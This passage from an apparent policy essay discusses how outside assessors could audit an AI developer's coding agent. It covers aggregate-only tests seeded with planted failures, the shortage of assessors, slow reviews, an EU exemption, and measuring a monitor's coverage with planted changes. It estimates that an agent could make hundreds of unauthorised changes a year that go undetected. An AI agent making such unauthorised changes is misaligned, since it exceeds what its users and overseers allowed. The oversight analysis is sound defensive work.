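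One partial solution is to use transcripts from customers who agree to share them, though these customers may not be typical. Another is for the assessor to write a test, have the developer run it on real transcripts, and receive only the totals. The developer could send back false totals, but the assessor could reduce that risk by mixing in made-up transcripts with known failures and checking that they appear in the count. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure closed environments for similar reasons. These methods work best for failures that someone has already thought of, because a test that returns only totals can show an assessor only what it was written to find.

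The shortage of assessors may be the hardest objection to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He notes that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell works for a security vendor and offers no data, but a rough calculation supports his argument. If six people each spent 1,600 hours a year reading the coding agent's transcripts, and each transcript took ten minutes, they would read 57,600 a year, or about 0.6% of the total. If they could recognise 80% of failures and found none, then by the rule of three the agent could still be making about 650 unauthorised changes a year, 13 times the break-even figure.

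Outside reviews can also be too slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. A developer that releases a new version of its agent every two weeks would have replaced the reviewed version several times before such a review came out.

The EU Code exempts developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can justify having no outside check. The exemption also gives developers little incentive to help train or fund more evaluators. A central fund would help ease the shortage, because evaluators could hire people without first winning a contract from a particular developer.

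A small team can still do useful work if it tests the monitor instead of reading transcripts in bulk. With about 250 realistic planted changes, six people could measure 80% coverage to within about five percentage points. They could repeat the test after each major release and leave the daily reading to the monitor.
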